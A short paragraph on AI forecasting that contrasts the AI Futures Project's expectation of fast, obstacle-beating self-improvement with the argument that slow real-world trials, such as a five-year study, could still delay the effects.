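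People disagree about both when AI will be able to improve itself and whether that will overcome obstacles to deployment. The AI Futures Project expects self-improvement soon and expects it to overcome those obstacles. It could be right about the date but wrong about the obstacles, because an AI that redesigned itself in 2028 might still have to wait until 2033 for the results of a five-year trial.
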